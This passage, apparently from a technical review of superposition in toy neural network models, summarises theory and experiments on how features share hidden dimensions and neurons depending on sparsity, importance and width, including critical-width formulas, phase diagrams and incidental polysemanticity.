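Cowsik and colleagues had found the same two regimes from their own calculation. The loss is of order $p$ in very narrow layers and of order $pE/m$, up to logarithms, once $m$ is much larger than $E$. They also proved that no other function applied to each output separately can improve on the second rate, because the noise has already destroyed some of the information about the feature's value.

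The two papers disagree about narrow layers. Cowsik and colleagues saw features become alike across the whole range they tested and attributed the differences in small models to the small number of features. Guo and colleagues still found two distinct groups at $n=10{,}000$. The widths in the first study may rarely have been small enough to produce two groups, or the separate reading matrix may make a difference. The assumption that a model treats identical features equally is safe only above the critical width.

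In the 3,200 training runs of Ivanov and colleagues, the capacities added up to approximately $m$. This doesn't show how capacity was divided among the features, because the total would be the same with $m$ dedicated dimensions, $r$ features at $m/r$ each, or all $n$ features at $m/n$ each. Their sweep probably includes both phases. At their highest sparsity, about 10 of the 1,024 features were active on average, for which the formula gives a critical width of 47, and their narrowest models had 16 dimensions.

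The approximation has two known weaknesses. The first is that it assumes the noise is normally distributed. In wide layers, training produces noise with a thinner positive tail, so less of it passes through the ReLU and the true loss is slightly lower than predicted. This gap disappears as $m/n$ goes to zero.

The second is more serious and concerns the numerical factor in $m^*$. For active values with mean $\bar v$ and variance $\sigma_v^2$, the general formula is

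$$m^*=\frac{4\sigma_v^2}{\bar v^2+\sigma_v^2}\,E\ln\frac nE$$

The factor is 1 for values uniform between 0 and 2. If active features all had the same value, the factor would be 0, because longer vectors could then compensate for the bias exactly. But in trained models the critical width rises as the values become more alike. The numerical version of the approximation also predicts this rise, so the error comes from the simplifications behind the formula.

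Independence also matters. Guo and colleagues made the number of active features vary more from input to input while keeping its mean at 20. This raised both the critical width and the loss above the transition.

### Can the features be read back?

A low average error doesn't guarantee that one can tell from the output which features were active. In *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026) study when the ReLU model's output is positive for exactly the active features, with each feature either 0 or 1. They assume that the embedding vectors have certain properties and prove what follows, without training a model.

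Take vectors of length 1 that form a tight frame, and let $\mu$ be the largest overlap between any two of them. Without noise, the readout is 1 for an active feature and 0 for an inactive one, so the natural threshold is halfway between. The model makes a mistake only if the noise on some feature exceeds 1/2. Bounding the chance of this for one feature and adding up over all $n$ shows that the model identifies every active feature with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$ if

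$$E\le m\Big(\frac1{8\ln(2n/\varepsilon)}-\frac\mu6\Big)$$

If all overlaps are small, the width only needs to exceed $E$ by a large multiple of $\ln n$, which scales nearly the same way as the critical width. Guo and colleagues point out that the width at which a single threshold can no longer decode the features is roughly the width below which training stops representing all of them.

The constants differ greatly, however. With 10,000 features and a 90% chance of success, the guarantee requires about 98 dimensions per active feature even when $\mu$ is negligible. At $E=50$ that is 4,900 dimensions, compared with a critical width of 265. The guarantee is stricter because one mistake among 10,000 features counts as a failure but adds little to a squared-error loss. The proof also uses general-purpose bounds, so a smaller width may be enough.

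The guarantee covers only typical inputs. If an opponent chooses the active features, their overlaps with some other feature can all have the same sign and add up instead of partly cancelling. Ivanitskiy and colleagues show that, in this worst case, tight frames with equal-sized overlaps handle only about $\sqrt m/2$ active features when $n$ is much larger than $m$. In one of their examples, where 50 features share 25 dimensions, their theorem guarantees correct readings for every set of up to 3 active features, but they also show a set of 6 that the model reads correctly.

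These theorems show that equal sharing can work, but not that training will produce it. They also can't apply to partial representation, because the bound is useless when a vector has length zero.

### Features that fire at different rates

Real features are unlikely to be equally common. Guo and colleagues therefore let the firing probability of the $i$-th most common feature fall as $i^{-\epsilon}$, with $n=10{,}000$ and $E=10$. At $\epsilon=0.2$, the most common feature is active about five times as often as the average one. In narrow layers, the model mostly represented the common features, and it added rarer ones as the width grew. Larger values of $\epsilon$ raised the critical width and lowered the loss.

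It may seem odd that common features come first, because rarity cancelled out when a very rare newcomer joined an incumbent in one dimension. Most of it cancels here too. Let $E_r$ be the mean number of active features among those represented. In the approximation above, representing feature $i$ gains $4p_i/3$. Its own error and the noise it adds to other features are both proportional to $p_i$ as well, apart from a logarithm. Dividing by $p_i$ leaves the condition

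$$\frac{2m}{E_r}>\ln\frac1{p_i}+\Lambda$$

where $\Lambda$ is the average of $\ln(1/p_j)$ over the active represented features. A rarer feature needs a stronger negative bias, which is why it comes later, but being ten times rarer adds only 2.3 to the right-hand side.

Common features also get more space. Guo and colleagues measure this with the *leverage score*

$$h_i=\hat w_i^\top\Big(\sum_j\hat w_j\hat w_j^\top\Big)^{-1}\hat w_i$$

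where $\hat w_i$ is $w_i$ scaled to length 1 and the sum runs over the represented features. Leverage scores lie between 0 and 1 and always add up to $m$ if the vectors span the space. The variance of the noise on feature $i$ is roughly proportional to $1/h_i$.

Ivanov and colleagues use a Cauchy–Schwarz argument to show that leverage is an upper bound on capacity. The two are equal when the model uses its whole capacity budget. A feature can therefore have a leverage of 1 without having a dedicated dimension. For example, two vectors at 45° in a plane each have a leverage of 1 but a capacity of only 2/3. The bound also applies only when both quantities are calculated from the same vectors. Ivanov and colleagues keep the original lengths, while Guo and colleagues rescale the vectors first. For two opposite vectors of lengths 1 and 2, the capacities are 1/5 and 4/5, but both rescaled leverage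 scores are 1/2. The difference should be small when the lengths are similar.

In the trained models, more common features had higher leverage, shorter vectors and less negative biases. Guo and colleagues had predicted all three by treating the differences in frequency as small corrections to the uniform solution. A common feature contributes more to the loss, so the model gives it more space. It then receives less noise and needs a weaker bias, which allows its vector to be shorter. The predicted changes were too large, which is unsurprising because the method assumes small differences and some features are five times as common as the average.

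These results don't fit a single tight frame, where capacity is proportional to squared length and the shorter vectors of common features would have less capacity than the others. Common features must instead lie in less crowded directions. This could happen if the model has several blocks or leaves some capacity unused. We can't tell which from the main runs of Ivanov and colleagues, because all the features in them were equally sparse.

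The approximation also assumes that each feature overlaps evenly with all the others, common or rare. Guo and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which the common features had small, nearly equal overlaps with one another, so the noise on a feature depends on which others it overlaps with. The small cases suggest that common features overlap little with one another because overlapping with a rare feature does less damage than overlapping with a common one.

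The two phases exist only if feature frequencies are not too unequal. In runs with $E=1$, the groups remained distinct up to about $\epsilon=1$. At $\epsilon=2$, the lengths varied continuously from the most common feature to the rarest, with no clear line between represented and dropped features.

### Adding importance

None of these large-$n$ results varies importance. The approximation extends to it easily, although the experiments don't test the extension. With importance $I_i$, the condition for representing a feature becomes

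$$I_i\Big(\frac{2m}{E_r}-\ln\frac1{p_i}\Big)>\Lambda$$

where $\Lambda$ is now the average of $I_j\ln(1/p_j)$. Importance doesn't cancel as frequency does, because an unimportant feature offers a smaller gain but disturbs the others just as much. Suppose every feature is equally rare and all but one have importance 1. At twice the critical width, the remaining feature is worth representing if its importance is above 1/3, and at five times the critical width if it is above 1/9. These thresholds are probably too high, since the model could also give the feature a shorter vector or less space.

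The same reasoning gives a rough rule for how much space each feature gets. Its contribution to the loss is approximately proportional to $I_ip_i\ln(1/p_i)/h_i$. Minimizing the total while the $h_i$ add up to $m$ gives

$$h_i\propto\sqrt{I_i\,p_i\ln(1/p_i)}$$

with a maximum of 1. A feature four times as important gets twice the space. One that is five times as common as an average feature with $p=0.001$ also gets about twice the space. The quadratic model behaves similarly when kurtosis is very high: the capacity of a sharing feature is proportional to its coefficient, and the loss from dropping it is proportional to the coefficient squared.

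Dedicated dimensions reappear where the rule reaches its maximum of one dimension per feature. With 10,000 equally rare features in 1,000 dimensions, a typical feature has a tenth of a dimension, so a feature would need about 100 times the typical importance to get a whole one. If the typical feature has $p=0.001$, higher frequency alone can't achieve this under the rule, because $p\ln(1/p)$ would have to rise 100-fold to 0.69, and it never exceeds 0.37. The approximation doesn't cover features that are active on a large share of inputs.

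## Experiments: phase diagrams from trained toy models

The calculations so far identify low-loss arrangements, but they don't show whether gradient descent reaches them. To find out, researchers train many small networks and measure the capacity each feature receives. All the experiments in this section use independent features, and most use the ReLU autoencoder from the first section.

### Twenty features in five dimensions

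Elhage and colleagues started with $n=20$ features, $m=5$ dimensions and importances of $0.7^i$, so the first feature is almost 900 times as important as the last. They trained a linear model and several ReLU models, each at a different sparsity. For each feature, they plotted the length $|w_i|$ and the total squared overlap with the other features, $\sum_{j\ne i}(\hat w_i\cdot w_j)^2$. The length is near 1 if the model represents the feature and near 0 if it doesn't. The overlap is 0 if the feature has its own dimension. If the overlap is 1 or more, the other features can together activate the feature's direction as strongly as the feature itself does.

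The linear model gave each of the five most important features its own dimension, and so did the ReLU model when features were dense. As sparsity increased, features in the ReLU models began to share dimensions. The less important features did so first, in antipodal pairs, and the most important ones last. At high sparsity, every feature shared dimensions, and the models had positive overlaps and negative biases. Larger models, with 80 features in 20 dimensions and importances of $0.9^i$, showed much the same pattern.

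The formula for two features in one dimension predicts this order. Suppose a model can use only dedicated dimensions and antipodal pairs of unit vectors. To store feature 6, it has to pair it with one of the first five, and the loss is lowest if that is feature 5, the least important of them. Feature 6 has 0.7 times the importance of feature 5, so this lowers the loss once $p$ is below $4(0.7)/(2+5(0.7))=0.51$. To store feature 7 as well, feature 4 has to start sharing, and so on:

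| Firing probability | Features in antipodal pairs | Features with their own dimension |
| --- | --- | --- |
| above 0.51 | none | 1 to 5 |
| 0.37 to 0.51 | 5 and 6 | 1 to 4 |
| 0.24 to 0.37 | 4 to 7 | 1 to 3 |
| 0.14 to 0.24 | 3 to 8 | 1 and 2 |
| 0.07 to 0.14 | 2 to 9 | 1 |
| below 0.07 | 1 to 10 | none |

If features share dimensions only in pairs, five dimensions can hold at most ten features, but trained models can hold more. In a replication, *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) reports 16 or 17 features in 5 dimensions and 41 to 46 in 20, with capacities that summed to the limit of $m$. The table is therefore useful for predicting when sharing starts, but not once a model packs more than two features into a dimension.

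The basic results are unusually well replicated. Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI, among others, reproduced them before or soon after publication, writing their own code from a description in an early draft. Jeffrey Wu and Dan Mossing of OpenAI reported that this took "very little fuss". Together, these groups repeated the experiment above, both phase diagrams described next and the experiment with 400 features. In *Toy models of superposition 2*, Neubauer and Assis later reproduced Chen and colleagues' results for inputs with one active feature, then extended the training runs to lower sparsity.

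### Maps of the smallest cases

Many things change at once in a model with 20 features, so Elhage and colleagues trained models with two features in one dimension to isolate one feature. The first feature had importance 1. They varied the importance of the second from 0.1 to 10 and the firing probability of both from 1 down to 0.01. At each setting they trained ten models, discarded the one with the highest loss and averaged the other nine. They then repeated the experiment with three features in two dimensions, varying the importance of the third.

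Both trained maps show the same three regions (dropped, shared and dedicated) as the calculated maps, in the same places and with mostly sharp boundaries. The main visible difference is the blurry patch where the three regions meet, which McGrath's exact calculation explained.

Averaging could also blur a boundary. Suppose two dense features are equally important, and about half of the nine runs keep the first while the others keep the second. The second feature's average length is then around 1/2, even though its length is not near 1/2 in any single model.

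Shi and colleagues note that neither the map from training runs nor the map from lists of candidates directly shows the optimum. But the two methods fail in different ways and are unlikely to produce the same wrong map, so their agreement is good evidence that the boundaries for two and three features are approximately right.

### Four hundred equal features

To see what happens with many features, Elhage and colleagues trained models with 400 equally important features in 30 dimensions and varied the sparsity. The sum of all the squared lengths, written $\|W\|_F^2$, roughly counts the represented features. They plotted

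$$D^*=\frac{m}{\|W\|_F^2}$$

which is the number of dimensions per represented feature.

The curve of $D^*$ against feature sparsity has flat stretches at 1 and 1/2 rather than falling smoothly. At 1/2, the models' features formed antipodal pairs.

The capacities of individual features clustered at more values:

| Capacity | Arrangement |
| --- | --- |
| 3/4 | Tetrahedron: four features in three dimensions |
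| 2/3 | Triangle: three features in two dimensions |
| 1/2 | Antipodal pair |
| 2/5 | Pentagon: five features in two dimensions |
| 3/8 | Square antiprism: eight features in three dimensions |
| 0 | Dropped |

These are the small blocks from the section on marginal benefit. For example, when five features occupied three dimensions, three of them formed a triangle with capacity 2/3 each and the other two formed a pair at right angles to it, instead of all five getting 3/5 each. There was no cluster at 1, even though $D^*$ has a flat stretch there. When features are dense and equally important, a linear solution can keep any 30 directions equally well, and these needn't line up with individual features.

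The number of represented features was proportional to $m$ and hardly depended on $n$, as long as $n$ was much larger than $m$. The large-$n$ formula for a layer too narrow to represent every feature, $r=m/(p\ln(1/p))$, has the same two properties.

Pairs persist over a wide range of sparsity because adding more features brings a smaller benefit. Once every dimension holds a pair, any additional feature must overlap positively with another, which causes errors even when only one feature is active. For example, adding a fifth feature to two pairs in a plane can produce a pentagon. With unit vectors and no biases, the positive overlaps add an error of $0.32p$, almost as much as the $0.33p$ saved by representing the fifth feature. Negative biases and longer vectors reduce the added error to about $0.08p$, so pentagons do appear, but only once features are sparse enough that several are rarely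 active at once.

Elhage and colleagues wrote that the geometry seemed "too elegant to be true" and was probably at least partly specific to this model. Two of them, Tom Henighan and Chris Olah, later commented that the shapes are often cleaner when more features compete for the dimensions and when training lasts longer.

### Why capacity sticks at one half

Scherlis and colleagues compared this autoencoder with their own model, which sums its hidden values into a single number. They trained both with squaring, ReLU and GELU (a smoothed ReLU) as activation functions. One of the six features differed in importance from the other five, and the model had either three or five dimensions.

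Their own model behaved much as the exact solution for squaring predicts, whichever activation function they used.

In the autoencoder, the feature's capacity stayed close to 1/2 over a large part of the phase diagram. With six features in three dimensions, the feature still shared a dimension when it was orders of magnitude more important than any other, but with six features in five dimensions it did not.

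Scherlis and colleagues attribute the plateau to small blocks, presumably antipodal pairs. A rough calculation for the ReLU version shows why the plateau is so wide. Two opposite unit vectors each have a capacity of 1/2, whatever their importances, so importance can change a feature's capacity only by changing the vectors' lengths or by making a different arrangement better.

Let the varied feature have importance $V$ and the others importance 1, and let each feature be active with probability $p$. The model could shorten the partner's vector to reduce its interference with the more important feature. This helps only when both are active, so the gain is of order $Vp^2$. But it also makes the partner's own output wrong whenever the partner is active, which adds an error of order $p$. Balancing the two, and ignoring biases, gives a best shortening of about $Vp/16$. At $Vp=1$ this is 6%, which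 raises the important feature's capacity from 0.50 to only 0.53. If features are active on 1% of inputs, $V$ has to reach about 100 to produce even this small change.

The model could also give the important feature its own dimension. With six features in three dimensions, three pairs have a loss of $(V+5)p^2/6$. If the important feature has its own dimension, the other five have to fit into two. Suppose the model stores four of them as pairs and drops the fifth. Three pairs are then better as long as

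$$V<\frac2p-2.5$$

which is 17.5 at $p=0.1$ and 197.5 at $p=0.01$. For very sparse features, arranging the other five as a pentagon is better than dropping one. This lowers the limit to roughly $0.5/p$, or about 50 at $p=0.01$. The limit still grows without bound as features become sparser. In the quadratic model, by contrast, a feature in this setting always gets its own dimension once it is 2.5 times as important as the others.

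With five dimensions the answer is different because six features need only one pair. Pairing the important feature gives a loss of $(V+1)p^2/6$, and pairing two of the others gives $2p^2/6$. The second is lower for every $V$ above 1, so the important feature gets its own dimension at any sparsity. If a model stores all $n$ features in $m$ dimensions using only pairs and dedicated dimensions, exactly $2m-n$ features get their own dimension. That is four with six features in five dimensions and none with six in three. Importance can therefore affect which features get a dedicated dimension only when $2m>n$.

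Sachan found that the autoencoder's phase diagrams also looked quite different when the activation function changed. *Minor interpretability exploration 2 extending superposition* repeats the original experiments with most of the standard activation functions in PyTorch, a machine learning library. GELU and Softplus, which flatten out near zero for negative inputs, produced a lot of sharing, and with Softplus every feature shared regardless of importance. ELU and CELU, which can output negative numbers, produced less sharing. This fits the theory, in which two features can share a dimension with little added loss because the activation function removes negative interference. But some functions, such as Hardswish, led to sharing even with dense features, which the small calculations for ReLU don't explain.

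### Too little training, and a third regime

In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) mapped equally important features over a larger grid. The models had 20 dimensions and 20, 40, 80 or 160 features, with seven levels of sparsity from 0 to 0.99 and three random seeds per setting.

The models with 20 features were a control. They have a dimension for every feature, so features should never share dimensions in a fully trained model. But after 1,500 training steps, about 8% of features appeared to share at 95% sparsity and 82% at 99%. When Bal trained these models again for 8,000 steps, the sharing disappeared. A feature that is active on 1% of inputs appears in few training batches, so the model learns it slowly, and incomplete training can be mistaken for a shortage of dimensions.

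This warning applies to every diagram in this section, because researchers expect the most sharing in the sparsest settings. Undertraining is easy to catch when there are as many dimensions as features, since the right answer is known. With more features than dimensions, some sharing is expected, so undertraining is harder to spot.

For those models, Bal reports the following shares of features with a dedicated dimension:

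| Sparsity | 40 features | 80 features | 160 features |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.3 | 26% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.6 | 2% | 51% | 47% |
| 0.8 to 0.99 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Many of these numbers are too high to be shares of all features. Twenty dimensions can hold at most 20 dedicated features, which is 50% of 40 features, 25% of 80 and 12.5% of 160.

The formula is probably to blame. Bal scores each feature by

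$$\frac{|w_i|^2}{\sum_j(w_i\cdot w_j)^2}=\frac{C_i}{|w_i|^2}$$

This leaves out a step in the original definition, which first scales $w_i$ to length 1 in the denominator. The two definitions agree only for unit vectors. When features are dense and equally important, $W^\top W$ can be a projection onto any 20-dimensional subspace. Every feature's capacity then equals its squared length, so without the scaling every feature scores exactly 1, however little of a dimension it has. Bal gives an example of a feature that also scores 1 although its vector is about a millionth as long as the others, and takes this as a blind spot of the original measure, but that feature's capacity is practically zero under the original definition.

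The zeros in the last row are more reliable. A dedicated feature with length 1 scores 1 under either formula, so there seem to be no dedicated features at 80% sparsity or above. Theory also predicts this. For equally important features, storing them in pairs is better than dropping some once sparsity exceeds about 43%, and the pairs fill all the dimensions if there are at least twice as many features as dimensions. The figure of 2% for 40 features at 60% sparsity also fits this prediction. The larger numbers in the table can't show how the boundary moves as features are added.

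With 160 features at 99% sparsity, Bal found what looked like a third regime, called *diffuse sharing*. Every feature scored about 0.08, below Bal's 0.1 threshold for counting a feature as dropped. But their squared lengths averaged 1.40, so the model clearly represented them. Each feature overlapped slightly with many others instead of sharing with one partner. Bal left open whether anyone had described this arrangement before.

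This result matches what Guo and colleagues call full representation. Multiplying the score by the squared length gives a capacity of about 0.11, close to the $20/160=0.125$ each feature would get if the 20 dimensions were shared equally. On average 1.6 features are active at a time, so the critical width from the large-$n$ theory is $1.6\ln(160/1.6)\approx7$, well below 20. The theory's formula gives a loss of about 0.10, compared with 0.136 in training and 0.53 for a model that represents nothing, which is fairly good agreement for a formula that assumes far more features.

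Bal also trained a model on 32 features of unequal importance ($0.9^i$) in 8 dimensions, at 95% sparsity. The model represented the 22 most important features and dropped the other ten. Each of the top two features shared a dimension with a feature about half as important, in a nearly perfect antipodal pair (cosine below −0.999). As in the six-feature experiment, even the most important features share dimensions when the model has so many to store.

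### Changing how rare one feature is

In the diagrams so far, all the features in a model had the same sparsity. Elhage and colleagues also trained models with five equally important features in two dimensions. Four of the features were active on 5% of inputs, and the researchers varied how often the fifth was active.

When all five features were equally sparse, they formed a regular pentagon. Making one feature more common pushed its neighbours away, and making it rarer let them move closer. This change was gradual until the feature was about 2.5 times rarer than the others, when the best solution switched to two antipodal pairs and dropped the rare feature.

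Many runs got stuck in the worse of the two shapes. Elhage and colleagues used these runs to trace how each shape's loss changed with sparsity. The two loss curves crossed at the switch, which confirms that the best shape changes abruptly.

In the two-feature calculation, the new feature's rarity cancelled out because the new feature could pair with the existing one. Here, the other four features already fill both dimensions with pairs, so a fifth vector has to overlap positively with at least one of them. That feature then causes an error in the fifth feature's output even when the fifth feature is inactive. This error doesn't shrink as the fifth feature becomes rarer, but the benefit of representing the feature does.

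We can also estimate where the switch should happen by comparing a regular pentagon to two pairs. If we count only inputs with one active feature, the rare feature should be dropped when it is five times rarer than the others. Inputs with more than one active feature hurt the pentagon more, because any two of its features interfere, whereas with two pairs only partners do. Including these inputs moves the estimate to about three times, close to the observed 2.5.

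### When every feature has a different sparsity

Jain (2024), in *Effects of Non-Uniform Sparsity on Superposition in Toy Models*, gave all five features different sparsities, again in two dimensions. There were four scenarios, with eight random seeds each:

| Scenario | Result |
| --- | --- |
| More important features are denser | The more important features often get their own dimension, and less important ones share |
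| More important features are sparser | Every represented feature shares |
| Sparsity is random | A mixture of the first two |
| Equal importance, different sparsities | The densest features are dropped, and nearly all the others share |

The first two results fit the theory. In the first scenario, the top features are important and often active, which makes their dimensions the hardest to share, so they keep dedicated ones. In the second, the important features are rarely active and the frequently active ones matter little, so there is less reason to give any feature its own dimension.

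The last result surprised Jain, and it seems to conflict with the pentagon experiment, where the model dropped the rarest feature. Other work also found that common features take priority. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) used a similar model with unequal frequencies and found that more frequent features tended to have longer vectors. Guo and colleagues found the same priority in narrow layers in their large-$n$ runs.

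Two readers suggested explanations. One argued that dense features take up the most room, so a model can fit several sparser features in their place. The other suggested that the bias takes over for a feature that is nearly always active, since the model can predict it every time.

A small calculation supports both. Suppose one feature is active on every input and the other four are each active on 20% of inputs, all with the same importance. If the model drops the dense feature and outputs its average, the remaining error for that feature is $1/12$, or 0.083. The other four features can then form two pairs, for a total loss of 0.110. If the dense feature keeps its own dimension instead, only two of the others can share the remaining dimension and the model has to drop the other two, which raises the total loss to 0.127.

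The result reverses if the four sparse features are active on less than about 15% of inputs, because dropping two of them then adds little error. Whether the model should drop the common or the rare features therefore depends on the probabilities. Dropping a feature that is active with probability $p$ gives an error of $p/3-p^2/4$, which rises until $p=2/3$ and then falls because the bias predicts the feature better. In the pentagon experiment every feature was sparse, and in this range a more common feature varies more, so dropping it adds more error.

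Jain concluded that importance has more influence than sparsity on which features get a dedicated dimension. The four scenarios don't establish this, because each uses one pattern of sparsities and the comparison would depend on how widely importance and sparsity vary. In the equal-importance scenario, the model dropped the densest features, even though they would have been the natural candidates for dedicated dimensions.

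Jain's models represented at most four of the five features, and most represented about three. Jain also compared larger models, with 80 features in 20 dimensions, by the square root of the total squared length. This was 7.55 for a model with uniform sparsity, while the maximums for the four scenarios without uniform sparsity ranged from 4.98 to 6.6. Squaring these values suggests about 57 represented features with uniform sparsity and at most 25 to 44 in the four scenarios.

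Unequal sparsity doesn't always reduce the number of represented features. In the pentagon experiment, models with unequal sparsities represented all five features until one became about 2.5 times rarer than the rest. Average sparsity may account for much of the difference between the uniform model and the others, because the uniform model used one chosen level of sparsity and the others mixed dense and sparse features. Unequal sparsity also needn't disturb the overall geometry. Ivanov and colleagues trained a model with 1,024 features in 256 dimensions and sparsities from 0.1 to 0.9, and found the same kind of linear relation between capacity and squared length as in their uniform models.

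## Experiments: when dimensions are neurons

The phase diagrams show which features get their own direction. That direction is a neuron only if it lies along an axis of the hidden layer, and in the models so far nothing ties features to the axes, because rotating the hidden space leaves the loss unchanged. Two simple ways to break this symmetry are to apply an activation function to the hidden layer or to add an *L1 penalty*, the sum of the absolute values of the hidden activations, to the loss. Among vectors of a given length, the penalty is smallest for those that lie along an axis.

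### A ReLU on the hidden layer

Elhage and colleagues first added a ReLU to the hidden layer of their autoencoder:

$$h=\mathrm{ReLU}(Wx),\qquad x'=\mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h+b)$$

One can now read $W$ directly, because the entry in row $k$ and column $i$ is how strongly feature $i$ drives neuron $k$. A monosemantic neuron has only one large weight in its row. The models had 5 neurons and 10 features, and feature $i$ had importance $0.75^i$. Models this small were hard to optimize, so Elhage and colleagues trained 1,000 at each sparsity and kept the one with the lowest loss.

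As sparsity increased, the neurons went from responding to one feature each to responding to a few, and then to more. At intermediate levels of sparsity, the same model contained some neurons that responded to one feature and others that responded to several. The best weights kept the same layout over ranges of sparsity. Elhage and colleagues thought this looked like a phase change in neurons, although they weren't sure how to make the idea precise.

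Features that shared neurons typically used a set of several. An antipodal pair can't fit on one ReLU neuron, because the neuron can't go below zero, but sets of neurons can do the same job. Five neurons form ten different pairs, so let each of the ten features have its own pair, with a weight of 0.71 on those two neurons and −0.71 on the other three. If one feature is active at 0.6, its two neurons take the value 0.42 and the others stay at zero. The feature's own output is then $2\times0.71\times0.42=0.6$. A feature that has one of these neurons in its pair receives +0.3 from it and −0.3 from the other, which cancel. A feature that has neither receives −0.6, which the output ReLU turns into 0. Every neuron here responds to four features, yet all ten come through exactly as long as only one is active. (This is a hand-built example, and trained weights needn't look like it.)

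The experiment is a weak test of whether features line up with neurons, as Elhage and colleagues acknowledge. The network doesn't need a hidden ReLU to copy its input, and training bypasses the ReLU wherever possible. If the hidden layer has biases, training makes them positive. The neurons then stay above zero, where ReLU leaves their values unchanged, and the output biases can subtract the added constant. This is equivalent to the earlier model without a hidden ReLU, whose hidden space can be rotated freely. Leaving out the hidden biases, as in the formula above, helps only when there are few features. With many features, the network can simulate a bias by averaging over them.

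Because the results come from the best of 1,000 runs, they also describe good solutions more than typical training, though the typical solutions were often similar. The findings seem solid. In a comment published with the paper, Marius Hobbhahn, a PhD student at the University of Tübingen, reported that he had replicated all these experiments with identical results.

### A task that needs the ReLU

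Elhage and colleagues then chose a task that a linear hidden layer can't do. Each feature is zero with probability $S$ and otherwise uniform between −1 and 1, and the network has to output its absolute value. The input and output weights are now separate:

$$h=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_1x),\qquad y'=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_2h+b)$$

Since $|x|=\mathrm{ReLU}(x)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, computing the absolute value of a feature needs two neurons, one for positive values and one for negative. A network with 3 features and 6 neurons learned exactly this solution, and all its neurons are monosemantic. The number of neurons a feature needs therefore depends on the computation.

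The two neurons don't always contribute equally. If a feature is dense, meaning active on every input, a neuron that responds only to positive values can account for a fifth of the variance of $|x|$, and adding the other neuron accounts for the remaining four fifths. Because the second neuron adds more than the first, the allocation rule implies that a dense feature should get two neurons or none. For a very sparse feature, each neuron accounts for half the variance.

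The main experiment used 40 neurons and 100 features with importances of $0.8^i$. At two neurons per feature, 40 neurons are enough for 20 features, and the other 80 account for only about 1% of the total importance. Each neuron represented a single feature when features were dense, but when they were sparse enough, features shared neurons, and the network approximated the absolute values of more features than it could have with dedicated neurons.

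At intermediate sparsity, many neurons stayed monosemantic while some became highly polysemantic. Neurons for the most important features tended to be monosemantic. The loss weights features, not neurons, so whether a neuron is monosemantic here depends on the feature it carries. The order matches the models with 20 features in five dimensions, where the least important features were the first to share dimensions.

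Many neurons were neither pure nor thoroughly mixed. They had one *primary* feature with a large weight and one or more *secondary* features with small weights. Suppose the weights are 1 and 0.2, and only one of the two features is active at a time. Every activation above 0.2 then comes from the primary feature, while weaker activations can come from either. Someone who looked only at the inputs that activate the neuron most strongly would call it monosemantic. (Researchers have described similar neurons in language models.)

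The experiment can't show how much sharing improved performance. Changing the sparsity changes the task, so the losses at different sparsities aren't comparable.

### Asymmetric superposition

Elhage and colleagues also examined one absolute-value network with only a little sharing. Most of its neurons computed one side of one feature in the expected way. A few showed a pattern the researchers call *asymmetric superposition*, in which two features enter a neuron with very different weights.

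Take a neuron that computes $h=\mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1-\tfrac12x_2)$. It responds to positive values of feature 1 and negative values of feature 2. The output weights are the reciprocals, so output 1 receives $\tfrac12h$ and output 2 receives $2h$:

| Only active feature | $h$ | Output 1 (correct value) | Output 2 (correct value) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $x_1=0.6$ | 1.2 | 0.6 (0.6) | 2.4 (0) |
| $x_2=-0.6$ | 0.3 | 0.15 (0) | 0.6 (0.6) |

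With equal weights of 1 and −1, both errors would be 0.6. The unequal weights reduce the error on output 1 to a quarter of that and quadruple the error on output 2.

A second neuron, active when feature 1 is positive, corrects the large error through a strong negative weight on output 2. Suppose its activation is $x_1$ and the weight is −5. In the first row of the table, output 2 then receives $2.4-3=-0.6$, which the final ReLU turns into 0. The drawback appears only when both features are active. If $x_1=0.6$ and $x_2=-0.6$, then $h=1.5$ and output 2 receives $3-3=0$ instead of the correct 0.6, so the network misses feature 2. Such inputs are rare if the features are sparse.

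The inhibition is essential. If the input weights are $a$ and $-1/a$, and we count only inputs with one active feature, the error without inhibition is proportional to $I_1/a^4+I_2a^4$, which is at least $2\sqrt{I_1I_2}$ whatever $a$ is. Ignoring the negative side of feature 2 gives an error of only $I_2$ on the same scale, so sharing is always worse if feature 1 is more important. With inhibition, only $I_1/a^4$ remains. At $a=2$ this is $I_1/16$, so sharing is better if feature 2 has more than a sixteenth of the importance of feature 1. If importances fall as $0.8^i$, that covers features up to 12 places down the list from feature 1.

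This calculation doesn't count the inhibiting neuron. Two neurons could represent the two sides separately without interference, so the pattern saves space only if the inhibiting neuron also has other uses. Elhage and colleagues left a few of the network's weights unexplained, though they believe these act as small biases that apply only under certain conditions.

### Two features on one neuron by accident

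The ReLU autoencoder and the main absolute-value experiment both had more features than neurons. *What Causes Polysemanticity?* (Lecomte et al.) shows that even when there are enough neurons for every feature to have its own, features can end up on the same neuron by chance and stay there. Lecomte et al. call this *incidental polysemanticity*.

*Incidental polysemanticity*, a preliminary report on this work, describes an autoencoder much like the original toy model. It has at least as many hidden neurons as features, an L1 penalty on the hidden layer and no hidden ReLU. Exactly one feature is active on each input, always at strength 1, so the hidden layer simply equals that feature's embedding vector. The loss is

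$$L=\sum_i\Big[(1-|w_i|^2)^2+\sum_{j\ne i}\mathrm{ReLU}(w_i\cdot w_j)^2+\lambda\sum_k|W_{ki}|\Big]$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

At the start, every feature has small random weights on all the neurons. If we ignore interference and a constant factor, training changes the size of each weight at the rate

$$(1-|w_i|^2)\,|W_{ki}|-\lambda$$

The growth term is proportional to a weight's current size, but the penalty subtracts the same amount from every weight. Large weights therefore grow and small ones shrink to zero. As the vector's length approaches 1, the growth term weakens and more weights fall below the threshold, until only one is left. The feature ends up on whichever neuron had the largest weight at the start.

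With $m$ neurons, two given features have their largest weights on the same neuron with probability $1/m$. What happens next depends on the signs. If both weights have the same sign, the features interfere, and the one with the larger weight pushes the other off. If the signs are opposite, the output ReLU removes the interference, so nothing separates the two features. Half of all collisions are of this harmless kind. There are $n(n-1)/2$ pairs of features, which gives an expected number of shared neurons of about

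$$\frac{n(n-1)}2\cdot\frac1m\cdot\frac12\approx\frac{n^2}{4m}$$

Experiments with 256 features and between 256 and 4,096 neurons agreed well with this formula. It predicts about 64 shared neurons at the smallest width and 4 at the largest. Reducing the expected number to one would take 16,384 neurons, or 64 per feature.

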